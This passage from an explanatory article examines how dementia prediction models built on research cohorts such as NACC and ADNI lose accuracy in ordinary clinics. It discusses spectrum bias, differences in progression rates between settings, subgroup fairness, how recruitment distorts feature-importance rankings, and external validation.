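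Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism through distance from the diagnostic cut-off. Every test has some error, and a small error can put someone near the cut-off on the wrong side but rarely matters for someone far from it. Doctors also need less help with the distant cases because, as *Tips for learners of evidence-based medicine* points out, they don't need a test when a disease is already obvious.

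The same reasoning applies to people without dementia. Those who see a doctor about their memory are closer to the cut-off than healthy volunteers are. Depression can slow their thinking and impair their concentration. Someone with poor hearing may mishear a list of words and so fail to repeat it, and someone with poor sight may fail to copy a drawing. Old strokes can affect both test scores and brain scans. Each of these conditions lowers specificity in a clinic if few people in the training data had it.

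Test developers have long worked with similar contrasts. Most of the studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of cognitive screening tools validated for older adults in Iran* compared patients from specialist clinics with their healthy companions and relatives. *Diagnostic Accuracy of 10/66 Dementia Protocol in Fijian-Indian Elders*, however, kept people with MCI in the comparison group because removing them would have made the test look more accurate than it was. *Validation of the German Montreal-Cognitive-Assessment-H for hearing-impaired* warns that controls without any abnormal history may not represent the general population.

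Specificity can fall when a model moves from a research centre to an ordinary practice, even though dementia is less common there. This seems to contradict a general rule from Usher-Smith and colleagues, that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity but higher specificity where disease is rare. Their simulations draw everyone from one continuous distribution, so when prevalence falls, people without the disease also move further from the cut-off. That is a fair description of taking a test from a memory clinic to a screening programme. But research centres recruit their healthy group separately, and its members may be healthier than the people without dementia in an ordinary practice.

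The next table uses the sensitivities calculated above. For specificity, suppose the model leaves 95% of healthy people and 75% of people with other illnesses unflagged. Its specificity is then 93% in the cohort if healthy people make up 90% of the controls, and 81% in the practice if they make up 30% of the patients without dementia.

| Calculation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
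|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured in the cohort | 30% | 81% | 93% | 83% |
| Adjusted for prevalence only | 5% | 81% | 93% | 38% |
| Adjusted for prevalence and type of patient | 5% | 67% | 81% | 16% |

Adjusting only for prevalence would still give a predictive value more than twice the true one. Usher-Smith and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. In a practice where 10% of patients are infected, the test's positive predictive value would be estimated at 78% from a study comparing hospital patients with orthopaedic patients, but at 50% from a study in the general population.

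The size of the effect varies in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a clear link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. Few developers publish sensitivity separately for mild and moderate dementia, or specificity for patients with depression, so a reader may have to ask for these figures or try a range of plausible values.

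### How often MCI progresses in different settings

For a model that predicts progression, the equivalent of prevalence is the share of people with MCI who develop dementia within the model's time window. Mitchell and Shiri-Feshki's *Rate of progression of mild cognitive impairment to dementia* (2009) pooled 41 cohort studies and found that 9.6% of people with MCI developed dementia each year in specialist settings, compared with 4.9% in the community. The rates for Alzheimer's disease alone were closer, at 8.1% and 6.8%. The community rate for Alzheimer's is higher than the community rate for all dementia, presumably because different studies contributed to the two averages, so the size of the gap between settings is uncertain.

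Farias and colleagues (2009) found a wider gap, with 13% of people with MCI progressing each year in a clinic sample and 3% in a community sample. ADNI's progression rate is towards the upper end. In *A Clinical Index to Predict Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Dementia*, 43% of 382 ADNI participants with MCI affecting memory progressed to probable Alzheimer's disease within three years. At the pooled rates from 2009, about 26% of people in specialist settings and 14% in the community would develop dementia in that time.

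More recent figures allow a direct comparison with NACC. *Subcortical gray matter volumes and 5‐year dementia risk* (Rosbergen, van der Veere and colleagues, 2025) followed people who had MRI scans in NACC, at a memory clinic in Amsterdam and in a study that invited all middle-aged and older residents of a Rotterdam district. The last column of the table shows the corrected risk when a model trained on the NACC group predicts a five-year risk of 50%.

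| Cohort | Developed dementia within five years of an MCI diagnosis | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| NACC | 266 of 722 (37%) | 50% |
| Amsterdam memory clinic | 218 of 710 (31%) | 43% |
| Rotterdam residents | 19 of 229 (8%) | 13% |

The correction makes a modest difference in the memory clinic and a very large one among the Rotterdam residents. The figures are simple proportions that don't account for people lost to follow-up. With only 19 cases, the Rotterdam figure could easily be a few points off, but it is still far below those of the two clinic-based cohorts.

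The rate can be higher than that even in people recruited from the population. *Higher risk of progression to dementia in mild cognitive impairment cases* (Roberts, Knopman and colleagues, 2014) reports on 534 people with MCI, aged 70 or older, from a population-based cohort in Minnesota. About 7% progressed to dementia each year, and 38% returned to normal cognition at some point. A clinic should therefore use its own progression rate if it has one, or a rate from patients of similar age whose doctors diagnosed MCI in a similar way.

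### Memory complaints at a research centre and in the community

The difference between settings is even greater for people who have noticed a decline but still score normally on tests. *Risk of progression from subjective cognitive decline to mild cognitive impairment* (Snitz, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared 195 participants at Pittsburgh's research centre with 1,181 people whom another study had recruited at random from voter lists in nearby towns. All had normal cognition at the start.

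| New MCI per year | Research centre | Nearby towns |
|---|---|---|
| People with memory complaints | 10% | 18% |
| People without them | 2% | 14% |
| Everyone | 5% | 16% |

After adjustment for age, sex and education, complaints multiplied the rate of new MCI by 16 at the centre and by 1.2 in the towns. The first figure is imprecise because only eight people without complaints developed MCI at the centre. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 42, but the interval for the towns still lies well below it. *Subjective cognitive decline and rates of incident Alzheimer's disease*, which combined eleven cohorts, found the same pattern for dementia, with complaints raising the risk strongly in memory clinics and less in the community.

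These figures show that the prevalence correction can get the average risk about right while getting the risks for people with and without complaints badly wrong. Moving from an overall rate of 5% to one of 16% multiplies the odds by 3.6. If a model had learned the centre's rates, the correction would raise its predicted risk from 10% to 29% for people with complaints and from 2% to 7% for people without them. The actual rates in the towns were 18% and 14%.

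A "complaint" also meant something different in each place. People with complaints at the centre had sought an evaluation because they were concerned about their memory. In the towns, they had scored above the median on a questionnaire, and only 84 of the 592 said they were worried. Those who were worried had a higher risk of MCI. If a model has a yes-or-no input for memory complaints, its users need to know how complaints were defined in the training cohort.

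### How the diagnosis was made

MCI was more common in the towns than among people at a research centre, partly because the townspeople were nine years older on average. Snitz and colleagues also defined MCI differently in the two groups. At the centre, a panel considered test scores, medical history, everyday functioning and brain scans before diagnosing MCI, whereas in the towns a low average score in one area of thinking was enough. Memory was impaired in 76% of new cases at the centre but only 15% of those in the towns, so the people diagnosed with MCI in the two groups may have had largely different conditions.

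Qian, Wolters and colleagues compared NACC with three population studies in *APOE-related risk of mild cognitive impairment and dementia for prevention trials* (2017) and found the opposite pattern. Among cognitively normal people aged 65–69 with two copies of APOE ε4, 35% of those in NACC developed MCI or dementia within five years, compared with 9–10% in the population studies. Some of this gap must come from differences in how MCI was diagnosed and how often participants were seen. NACC clinicians saw participants annually and had no fixed cut-off for MCI. Rotterdam participants were seen every four or five years, and Qian and colleagues counted MCI only if someone had both a low or falling MMSE score and a memory complaint. The groups with two copies were also small, with 158 people in NACC and 11 in the smallest population study.

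Another difference is that the outcome in ordinary health records is often a billing code. A patient usually gets a dementia code only after someone notices a problem, a doctor investigates it and the clinic records the diagnosis. Many people with dementia never receive one. Some people without dementia may also have a code, for instance because a doctor entered it while still investigating.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have dementia, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 80 of them along with 90 other patients. Its positive predictive value is 80 ÷ 170, or 47%. If only half of the people with dementia have a dementia code in their records, and codes are equally likely for those the model flags and those it misses, evaluators who rely on codes would count only 40 flags as correct and report a positive predictive value of 24%. They would also record a prevalence of 5%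 instead of 10%, and a model corrected to that figure would predict who receives a code rather than who has dementia. They could also overestimate sensitivity, because doctors are more likely to diagnose advanced dementia, which is also easier for a model to detect.

One response is to avoid teaching the model that patients without a recorded diagnosis are healthy. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* describes a model trained on health records in which a recorded diagnosis counts as a case and everyone else's status is unknown. The method then assigns provisional diagnoses, based partly on outside estimates of how common the disease is in each racial group, so its results depend on those estimates.

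### Accuracy by race, sex and education

A model's average sensitivity can hide large differences between groups of patients. Ho, Charisis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification*, using MRI data from NACC, ADNI and related collections. The scans came from 6,584 non-Hispanic White participants (2,237 with Alzheimer's-type dementia), 1,263 African American participants (193 with dementia) and 713 Hispanic White participants (217 with dementia). Their model used the volumes of 144 brain regions to distinguish people with dementia from cognitively normal people.

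To rule out unequal numbers as the explanation, Ho and colleagues built a subset with 142 people with dementia and 142 without from each group, matched on age and sex. They trained and tested the model 100 times on different splits of this subset. The table shows the average share of people with dementia the model missed, with and without RegAlign, their training method for narrowing the gaps.

| Training data and method | White | African American | Hispanic |
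|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, standard training | 12% | 30% | 26% |
| White participants only, standard training | 18% | 34% | 36% |
| All groups, RegAlign | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| White participants only, RegAlign | 11% | 20% | 18% |

RegAlign uses data from a small number of diagnosed people in the under-represented group, gives more weight to difficult and rare cases, and brings the groups' average predictions for each diagnosis closer together. It narrowed the gaps between groups considerably, but in one comparison, with training on Hispanic participants only, false alarms among Hispanic people rose from 15% to 18%.

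The gaps in the standard models are large, but each test contained only about 28 people with dementia per group. The 100 runs also reused the same people, so the very small p-values reported by Ho and colleagues make the results look more certain than they are. They suggest that biological differences between populations contribute to the gaps, but they didn't match participants on education, other illnesses or how they came to enrol, so differences in these could also explain the gaps. More severe dementia among White participants is an unlikely explanation, because in the full NACC data they had higher MMSE scores than the other two groups. The study left out people with MCI, so all these error rates come from an easier task than a clinic would face.

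In *Using Transfer Learning to Improve Algorithmic Dementia Classification*, Leist, Glymour and colleagues (2024) attribute differences between racial and social groups in earlier dementia algorithms to unequal sample sizes. Sample size may well have mattered, but the results from Ho and colleagues suggest that equal sample sizes alone won't remove the differences.

Accuracy can also differ by sex. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* describes a neural network trained on 432 ADNI participants, balanced by age and sex. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 88% for women and 79% for men. Clinical scores did not differ significantly between the sexes, so more severe disease among the women is unlikely to explain the gap.

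Claims to have removed such a bias need checking. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) reports that mitigation changed the "disparate impact" of models trained on 757 ADNI participants with MCI or Alzheimer's disease from 1.167 to 0.823. Disparate impact is the rate at which a model gives a particular result for one sex divided by the rate for the other, so 1 means parity. The imbalance changed direction and became slightly larger. Parity may also be the wrong aim, because if a disease is more common in one sex, an accurate model will flag that sex more often. Sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each sex are more useful to a clinic.

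Education affects accuracy partly through the cognitive tests. At the Pittsburgh centre, people with more schooling were more likely to develop MCI, the reverse of the usual finding. Snitz and colleagues suggest that standard tests are too easy for some highly educated people, who can decline noticeably and still score in the normal range. A model that relies on such scores may miss early decline in these patients. It may also wrongly classify lifelong low scores as decline in patients with little schooling. Developers who train on well-educated volunteers have few chances to notice that second error.

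## Checking which feature effects come from recruitment

Papers on dementia models often rank the inputs by feature importance, a score for how much the model's predictions depend on each one. A high rank for APOE ε4 or a low rank for education could result from who enrolled in the study rather than from dementia itself. If so, the ranking will be different in a clinic, and sometimes the direction of an effect will be too.

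### Permutation importance and SHAP values

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature no longer carries any information. An analyst measures the trained model's AUC on test participants, then shuffles one column of the data, such as years of education, so that everyone keeps their other values but receives somebody else's education. If the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.82, the importance of education is 0.03. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle many times and average the results.

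SHAP values explain one prediction at a time. As *Interpreting artificial intelligence models* notes, they come from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the payoff is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction. Suppose a model uses only a memory score and APOE status, its average prediction is 30%, and its prediction for one patient is 70%. The analyst starts from the average and introduces the patient's two values one at a time, in each possible order. While a value is still missing, the analyst substitutes other participants' values for it and averages the resulting predictions.

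| Order | Change due to memory score | Change due to APOE |
|---|---|---|
| Memory score first | 30% to 60% (+30) | 60% to 70% (+10) |
| APOE first | 45% to 70% (+25) | 30% to 45% (+15) |
| SHAP value (average) | +27.5 | +12.5 |

The two SHAP values add up to the 40 points that needed explaining. Developers rank features across a dataset by averaging each feature's SHAP values over participants, ignoring their signs. *Machine learning models identify predictive features of patient mortality across dementia types* ranks features this way with NACC data.

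Both methods describe how a model behaves on one sample, and neither identifies causes of dementia. Coaching a patient to do better on the memory test would lower the predicted risk without protecting the brain. A rating that clinicians use to make the diagnosis will also rank high, as a detailed CDR score did in a model in *Explainable AI toward understanding the performance of the top three TADPOLE Challenge*. If two brain volumes carry nearly the same information, shuffling one may hardly reduce the AUC, because the model still has the other.

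### How recruitment changes the scores

A feature looks unimportant when nearly everyone in the sample has the same value. In a logistic regression with unrelated inputs, a feature's SHAP value, measured in log odds, is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For a yes-or-no feature that a proportion p of people have, this gives:

average size of the SHAP value = size of the coefficient × 2p(1 − p)

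In the samples that Qian and colleagues used, 2.8% of NACC participants had not finished high school, compared with 11.4% in the Rotterdam study and 64.5% in a study of older Latinos around Sacramento, California. The factor 2p(1 − p) is therefore 0.05, 0.20 and 0.46 respectively. If the coefficient were the same, not finishing high school would be about eight times as important in the Sacramento study as in NACC, although its effect on a person's predicted odds would be identical.

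Entry rules can have the same result. ADNI accepted only people in good general health who had low scores on a depression scale and on a checklist for dementia caused by strokes (Gianattasio, Bennett and colleagues, 2021, *Generalizability of findings from a clinical sample to a community-based sample*). A model trained on ADNI has few patients to learn the effects of strokes or depression from, so a low importance ranking for either is no reason to ignore it in a clinic.

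Recruiters can also remove a feature's importance by enrolling groups that barely differ on it. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) analysed ADNI data in which the median age was 73.7 for cognitively normal participants and 74.0 for those with MCI or Alzheimer's disease. Dementia becomes much more common with age, but age alone would hardly help a model tell these two groups apart.

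A different distortion arises when people can enrol for either of two reasons. Suppose half of 1,000 people have a family history of dementia, and 20% of each half have memory complaints. Suppose also that dementia affects 30% of people with complaints and 5% of people without them, whatever their family history. A centre enrols everyone with a family history, complaints or both.

| | Family history | No family history |
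|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all 1,000 people | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Complaints, enrolled people | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Dementia, all 1,000 people | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Dementia, enrolled people | 50 of 500 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Among those enrolled, a family history appears to protect against dementia, with an odds ratio of 0.26, though it makes no difference in the full population. A model that also uses complaints would avoid this error, because enrolment here depends only on those two features. But real centres enrol people for many reasons, some of them unrecorded. The 400 people with neither a family history nor complaints are also missing from the training data, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. Shuffling the family-history column creates artificial records with neither feature, so permutation importance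 depends partly on those extrapolations.

Some features help a model only because, at research centres, they act as proxies for the diagnosis. *NACC Enrollment Factors and Incident Cognitive Impairment* (Norton, 2023) reports that a health professional had referred 44% of White NACC participants with MCI but only 15% of those with normal cognition, an odds ratio of 4.6. Referral source would therefore help a model detect MCI in NACC, but not in a memory clinic where every patient is referred. The identity of the centre is just as informative, because the share of participants with normal cognition varies widely between centres.

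### ADNI compared with a community study

Gianattasio and colleagues measured how large such differences are in practice by comparing ADNI with the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC). ARIC drew its participants in 1987–1989 from census, jury and motor-vehicle records in four US communities, and the ARIC data in the comparison came from a visit in 2011–2013. All the participants compared were Black or White and at least 65 years old.

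| | ADNI (1,787) | ARIC (6,445) |
|---|---|---|
| Education beyond high school | 85% | 52% |
| Male | 55% | 41% |
| Black | 4% | 24% |
| History of high blood pressure | 48% | 77% |
| At least one copy of APOE ε4 | 45% | 29% |
| MCI or dementia | 60% | 27% |
| MMSE score below 25 | 15% | 15% |

MCI and dementia were more than twice as common in ADNI as in the other cohort, but the same share of each cohort had a low MMSE score. Models trained on the two cohorts would therefore learn different relations between the score and the diagnosis.

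Gianattasio and colleagues tested whether risk factors had the same associations with test and scan results in both cohorts, and whether scan results had the same associations with test results. For each association, they fitted a regression to both cohorts together, adjusting for age, sex, education, race and dementia. Of 103 associations, 35 (34%) differed significantly between the cohorts, when chance alone would produce about five. Half of the 64 associations that were significant in at least one cohort differed. When the comparison included only White participants without dementia, 30% of associations still differed, so racial mix and dementia cannot fully explain the differences.

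| Association | ADNI | ARIC |
|---|---|---|
| APOE ε4 and an abnormal amyloid scan (odds ratio) | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Difficulty with everyday tasks and score for naming animals (standard deviations) | −0.49 | −0.17 |
| Ten more years of age and volume of brain regions that Alzheimer's disease affects (standardised) | −0.42 | −0.72 |

Associations were not always stronger in ADNI, as the effect of age on brain volume shows, and a few ran in opposite directions in the two cohorts. APOE ε4 was associated with worse results on all four cognitive tests in ADNI and on none of them in ARIC. Gianattasio and colleagues found no type of risk factor or outcome for which the cohorts reliably agreed, so their results don't identify features that are safe to carry over.

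The amyloid result would considerably change a ranking of features by importance. Entering the two odds ratios and the shares of APOE ε4 carriers into the SHAP formula makes the gene about 2.5 times as important for predicting amyloid in ADNI as in ARIC. Most of that difference comes from ADNI's higher odds ratio, and little comes from its larger share of carriers. In ADNI, about 78% of carriers had an abnormal scan, compared with 58% in ARIC, while the odds ratios imply a rate of roughly 30% among non-carriers in both.

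Selective enrolment could produce such a gap, but ADNI would need to over-represent people with amyloid, relative to people without it, about three times as heavily among carriers as among non-carriers. Part of the gap may instead come from differences in how the studies assessed scans. ADNI counted a scan as abnormal above a ratio of 1.11 and ARIC above 1.20, and they calculated the ratio from slightly different brain regions. The ARIC estimate is also imprecise because the study scanned only 345 people. ARIC excluded anyone with dementia, kidney failure or heavy alcohol use, so the comparison covers only people without dementia.

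ARIC is not a perfect standard either, because 5,765 of its 15,792 original participants had died by the time of the visit and 3,489 were unable or unwilling to attend. Results can also differ between community studies. *Race and Regional Differences in Risk Factors for Cognitive Impairment* (Windham, Griswold and colleagues, 2020) found that having less than 12 years of schooling was associated with twice the prevalence of MCI relative to normal cognition among White residents of one Minnesota county. ARIC's White participants near Minneapolis showed no such increase (ratio 0.63, confidence interval 0.31 to 1.28). Some of the differences between ADNI and ARIC could therefore have arisen even if both had recruited from the community.

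### Relative and absolute effects of APOE

Relative effects agreed better when Qian and colleagues followed cognitively normal people in NACC and three population studies. They calculated hazard ratios for MCI and dementia combined. A hazard ratio compares how quickly new cases appear in two groups.

| Feature | Range of hazard ratios across cohorts |
|---|---|
| One copy of APOE ε4, compared with none | 1.51–2.23 |
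| Two copies, compared with none | 2.63–3.57 |
| Each additional year of age | 1.08–1.16 |
| Less than high school, compared with high school | 1.41–1.86 |

The absolute risks differed much more, as the earlier comparison of people aged 65–69 with two copies showed. But the gap in that group disappears when only dementia is counted as an outcome. The five-year risk of dementia was 4.4% in NACC, 5.2% in Rotterdam and 4.8% in the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts. Although these figures are based on very few cases, they suggest that much of the excess in NACC came from diagnoses of MCI, for which the studies used different criteria.

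A prognostic model might therefore rank people correctly by APOE status in a new population while getting their percentage risks wrong. But the agreement is only moderate, because logistic and hazard models add effects on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio of 2.23 is nearly twice as large as one of 1.51.

We can expect better agreement from studies that follow people over time, because participants enrolled before they developed MCI or dementia. Enrolment could therefore depend on early signs of disease but not on the later diagnosis. Recruitment can still distort the effects of features that prompt people to enrol. Memory complaints predicted MCI far more strongly at Pittsburgh's research centre than in nearby towns. People often join a study because they are worried about their memory, whereas few know their APOE status beforehand.

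### Referral and race in NACC

Enrolment may also explain a racial difference in NACC that contradicts most other evidence. Earlier studies had reported a higher risk of dementia among Black Americans than White Americans, but in NACC, Black participants with MCI were less likely than White participants to progress to dementia. Gleason and colleagues investigated this contradiction in 2019, and Norton later presented their results to the research centres.

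| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| MCI at entry, later developed dementia | 47% | 31% |
| MCI at entry, referred by a health professional | 44% | 25% |
| Normal at entry, later developed MCI or dementia | 23% | 21% |
| Normal at entry, referred by a health professional | 15% | 8% |

Several centres had recruited Black participants through community outreach. White participants with MCI had more often come from a clinic, where people tend to go because they already have a problem. Participants referred by a health professional progressed faster than those who had come on their own initiative or through a relative or friend, by a factor of 1.46 among those with MCI and 1.39 among those with normal cognition. A family history of dementia was also associated with faster progression in both groups.

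The racial difference remained after adjustment for referral, family history, education, sex and several illnesses. The adjusted rate for Black participants with MCI was 0.71 times the rate for White participants (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.84). Leaving out referral and family history made little difference to the other estimates. Norton still regards recruitment as a source of bias in any comparison of Black and White participants in NACC. This is plausible, because NACC's few referral categories give little information about why a person joined, but the analysis does not prove it.

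A model that used race as an input would learn from these data to give Black patients with MCI a lower risk. Removing race might not solve the problem, because 30% of Black and 10% of White participants with MCI had active diabetes. A model without race could attribute part of the lower risk to diabetes, making diabetes look protective. For older NACC data, Norton recommends accounting for referral source and family history and keeping people whose answers are "unknown", since how much people know about their family's illnesses depends on access to health care.

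### Comparing importance rankings directly

The most direct test would be to train one clinical dementia model in the same way on a research-centre cohort and on a population cohort, then compare the feature importances. No published study appears to have done this. *Ranking and filtering of neuropathology features in the machine learning evaluation* (Rajab, Taketa and colleagues, 2024) came closest. It compared ADNI with the Cognitive Function and Ageing Studies (CFAS), a population-based project in the United Kingdom, but used features that pathologists measure after death.

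Both cohorts had the same 13 features, including the Braak stage of tau tangles. Rajab and colleagues ranked the features in each cohort with seven methods that score how strongly a feature is associated with dementia. They then measured agreement between the two cohorts' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that both rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Tau ranged from −0.36 to 0.21, and no value differed significantly from zero. Even at 0.21, only about 60% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Braak stage still ranked first in both cohorts when Rajab and colleagues averaged across the methods.

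The samples are too small to show that recruitment caused the disagreement. ADNI supplied 70 brains, all but eight (89%) from people with dementia, and CFAS supplied 177, about 60% from people with dementia. Pathologists also graded brain shrinkage differently, in four steps in ADNI but only as present or absent in CFAS. All the participants in both studies had agreed to donate their brains.

A model trained on the ADNI brains classified CFAS participants with 67% accuracy, close to the 71% that the best model trained within CFAS reached. Models that rank features differently can still have similar accuracy, because many of these features carry overlapping information. Neither result is impressive, since labelling everyone in CFAS as having dementia would be right about 60% of the time. The 94% accuracy within ADNI is not fairly comparable, because Rajab and colleagues had added 54 artificial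 people without dementia, constructed from the eight real ones, before testing.

Rankings can also change when the cohort stays the same. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, trained two kinds of neural network on MRI scans from NACC to recognise Alzheimer's disease. They used eleven explanation methods to map the parts of each image that most influenced the result. They then measured how much the most influential tenth of each map overlapped between the two networks, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

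With front-view slices, the overlap was 0.67 for the most consistent method. With side-view slices, there was little or none for any method. The networks also performed well on ADNI scans, but the maps were compared between networks, which does not show whether the explanations differed between cohorts. A study comparing cohorts would need to keep the type of network and the explanation method fixed, or it could mistake a difference between methods for an effect of recruitment.

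Most maps highlighted regions with a known connection to Alzheimer's disease, including the hippocampus and the fluid-filled ventricles. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out an effect of recruitment. In the training data, people with Alzheimer's disease were on average five years older than the cognitively normal group and less often female. Ventricles grow with age even in healthy people, so a network could use them partly to estimate age, as Martin and colleagues acknowledge. NACC's centres don't share a scanning protocol, so a network could also use image quality as a clue to the centre and hence to the likely diagnosis.

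### Causes and consequences as predictors

Causal reasoning offers a way to predict which features will transfer. In *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020) assume that how a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. For example, APOE ε4 contributes to Alzheimer's disease. If a new population has fewer carriers but the same biology, a carrier's risk is unchanged, and a model that predicts disease from APOE stays calibrated.

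If tau in spinal fluid rises because of the disease, the probability of high tau given the disease stays constant as prevalence changes. But the model estimates the probability of disease given high tau, which changes with prevalence just as a positive predictive value does.

Fehr and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. They drew a graph of the assumed causal links between cognitive impairment and 16 features, estimated the strength of the links from 1,737 ADNI participants, and generated artificial patients from the estimates. One set of models used causes of impairment, such as age, APOE, education, and amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, while another used consequences, including brain volumes and the MMSE score. They tested the models in populations with a mean age of 35 or 65, with far fewer APOE ε4 carriers, or with a different process governing tau.

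Logistic regression models built on causes stayed better calibrated than those built on consequences in all four populations. In the youngest population, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk grew by 0.9 percentage points for the model built on causes and by 30 points for the one built on consequences. In the population with fewer APOE carriers, the two models differed by less than one point. The AUC showed no consistent pattern, and models that used all the features discriminated best in every population.

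The simulation is weak evidence about real clinics, because its design largely guaranteed the main result. Fehr and colleagues used the same equation to generate impairment from its causes in every population, so a logistic model that used those causes would stay nearly calibrated. They had no data from a real clinic to test whether the equation holds there. The largest difference also came from an implausible population. Lowering the mean age from 74 to 35 reduced the prevalence of impairment only from 70% to 68%, because the direct effect of age estimated from ADNI was slightly protective.

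More importantly for models trained at research centres, the four populations did not differ in who enrolled. If a centre recruits people because they have dementia, the baseline risk is wrong even for a model that uses only causes of dementia, such as APOE, as it is for one based on brain volume.

It can also be hard to say which features are causes. Piccininni and colleagues treat tau as a consequence because their outcome is the disease process in the brain, while Fehr and colleagues treat it as a cause because their outcome is impaired thinking. Dropping every consequence would remove memory tests and brain scans, on which diagnosis largely depends. Piccininni and colleagues found in 100,000 simulated datasets that the best set of predictors within one population includes consequences of the outcome as well as causes. The theory is therefore less useful as a rule for choosing features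 than as a warning that models built on test scores and scans will probably need recalibration.

### Whether a representative sample is necessary

Some epidemiologists think a study's participants need not resemble the general population. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch made this case in *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013), and Chan and colleagues apply it to NACC. They argue that a representative sample accurately describes one population at one time, but a biological effect of an exposure on a disease should be much the same elsewhere. Estimating that effect requires enough people with and without the exposure, and a representative sample may contain too few. Only 1–2% of people carry two copies of APOE ε4, so a random sample of 1,000 would include 10 to 20 of them. A study that seeks them out can estimate their relative risk more precisely.

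For prediction, this argument holds when a feature has the same relation to dementia in both populations and enrolment has not distorted it. It then makes sense to train on a cohort with many unusual patients and correct the baseline risk afterwards. APOE fits this case, since its hazard ratios are fairly consistent.

The argument fails for absolute risk, which depends on how common the disease is among the patients being assessed. Gianattasio and colleagues report a general consensus that descriptive studies need representative samples, and a predicted risk of 20% is a descriptive claim about patients of a certain kind. Many useful predictors, such as a memory complaint or a referral, are not biological causes either, and there is no reason to expect them to mean the same thing everywhere.

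Even a true cause can have different effects in different groups. Gianattasio and colleagues think this probably explains many of the differences between ADNI and ARIC, because they chose measurements that both studies made in similar ways. For example, if the effect of APOE on amyloid depends on a person's other characteristics, each cohort's estimate could be correct for its own participants. Reweighting a cohort to resemble the target population can correct for this, but only if researchers measured the relevant characteristics and the cohort includes every kind of patient. Chan and colleagues accept that NACC may not meet these conditions in comparisons with national surveys.

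### Checks on a published ranking

A clinic can start by recalculating the average SHAP values with its own patients as the comparison group. This requires the model and the patients' features but no diagnoses, so the clinic can do it before testing accuracy. If education moves from tenth place to second, the model depends heavily on a relation it learned from people with little variation in schooling. The calculation cannot show whether that relation is correct.

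Other checks require the training data, and the developer may have to carry them out:

| Check | Result that points to recruitment |
|---|---|
| Compare each feature's spread in the cohort and the clinic | A feature with low importance hardly varied in the cohort |
| Retrain without referral source, centre and similar administrative fields | Performance falls sharply |
| Estimate effects separately by centre and by referral route | The size or direction of an effect changes |
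| Compare effects with those in population studies | An established risk factor appears harmless or protective |
| Repeat the ranking with another type of model and another explanation method | The ranking stays the same, so the choice of method is an unlikely explanation for a difference between cohorts |

Statistical significance is a poor guide in these comparisons because NACC is so large. Chan and colleagues recommend calculating how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to cancel an effect. Selective enrolment that favoured people with both the feature and dementia by only 10% would cancel an odds ratio of 1.1.

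## Reading tests on other research cohorts

In most published external validations, researchers took a model developed on one research cohort, usually ADNI, and tested it on another. The count from Xia and colleagues, in which the AUC fell in eight of eleven dementia studies, is weaker evidence than it looks. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more falls in eleven would occur about 11% of the time, and a fall of 0.01 counts the same as a fall of 0.2. The size of each change and the differences between the two cohorts are more informative.

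A second research cohort usually has different scanners, staff and laboratory methods from the first. Its participants may also be older, less educated or from another country. But they too volunteered for a study with long visits and repeated tests, and researchers often turned away people with other serious illnesses. Specialists made the diagnoses in both cohorts, often by similar criteria.

Testing a model on a second research cohort doesn't reveal errors that come from features the two cohorts share. For example, if both excluded people with depression, the test cannot show how often the model misclassifies depression as dementia. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one.

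### From ADNI to a European cohort

External tests were still rare in 2020. In *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models*, Birkenbihl, Emon and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first one for an AI model of dementia risk. Their model predicts how soon someone with normal cognition or MCI will be diagnosed with dementia. They trained it on 924 ADNI participants and tested it on AddNeuroMed, a cohort from six European sites.

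AddNeuroMed lacked some of the original model's inputs, so Birkenbihl and colleagues trained a reduced version with 32 inputs. Using fewer inputs lowered the c-statistic in ADNI from about 0.86 to 0.83. A published external result may therefore come from a simpler model than the one offered to a clinic.

The reduced model reached an AUC of 0.81 in AddNeuroMed, where 30 of 244 people developed dementia. Part of this performance comes from the model's use of starting diagnosis to separate people with MCI from those with normal cognition. In ADNI, 39% of people who started with MCI developed dementia, compared with 4% of those with normal cognition, so ranking participants by starting diagnosis alone would give an AUC of about 0.70.

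The test covered large demographic differences. On average, AddNeuroMed participants with MCI had 10 years of education, compared with 16 in ADNI, and were three years older. It was a weaker test of differences in scanners and protocols, because AddNeuroMed had modelled its procedures on ADNI's and Birkenbihl and colleagues reprocessed all the scans with the same software.

### What propensity matching adds

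Birkenbihl and colleagues then asked whether the model would do better on Europeans who resembled ADNI participants. They used propensity matching, which starts with a logistic regression. Here the regression used age, sex, education, APOE ε4 and MMSE score to estimate each person's probability of being in ADNI, called the propensity score.

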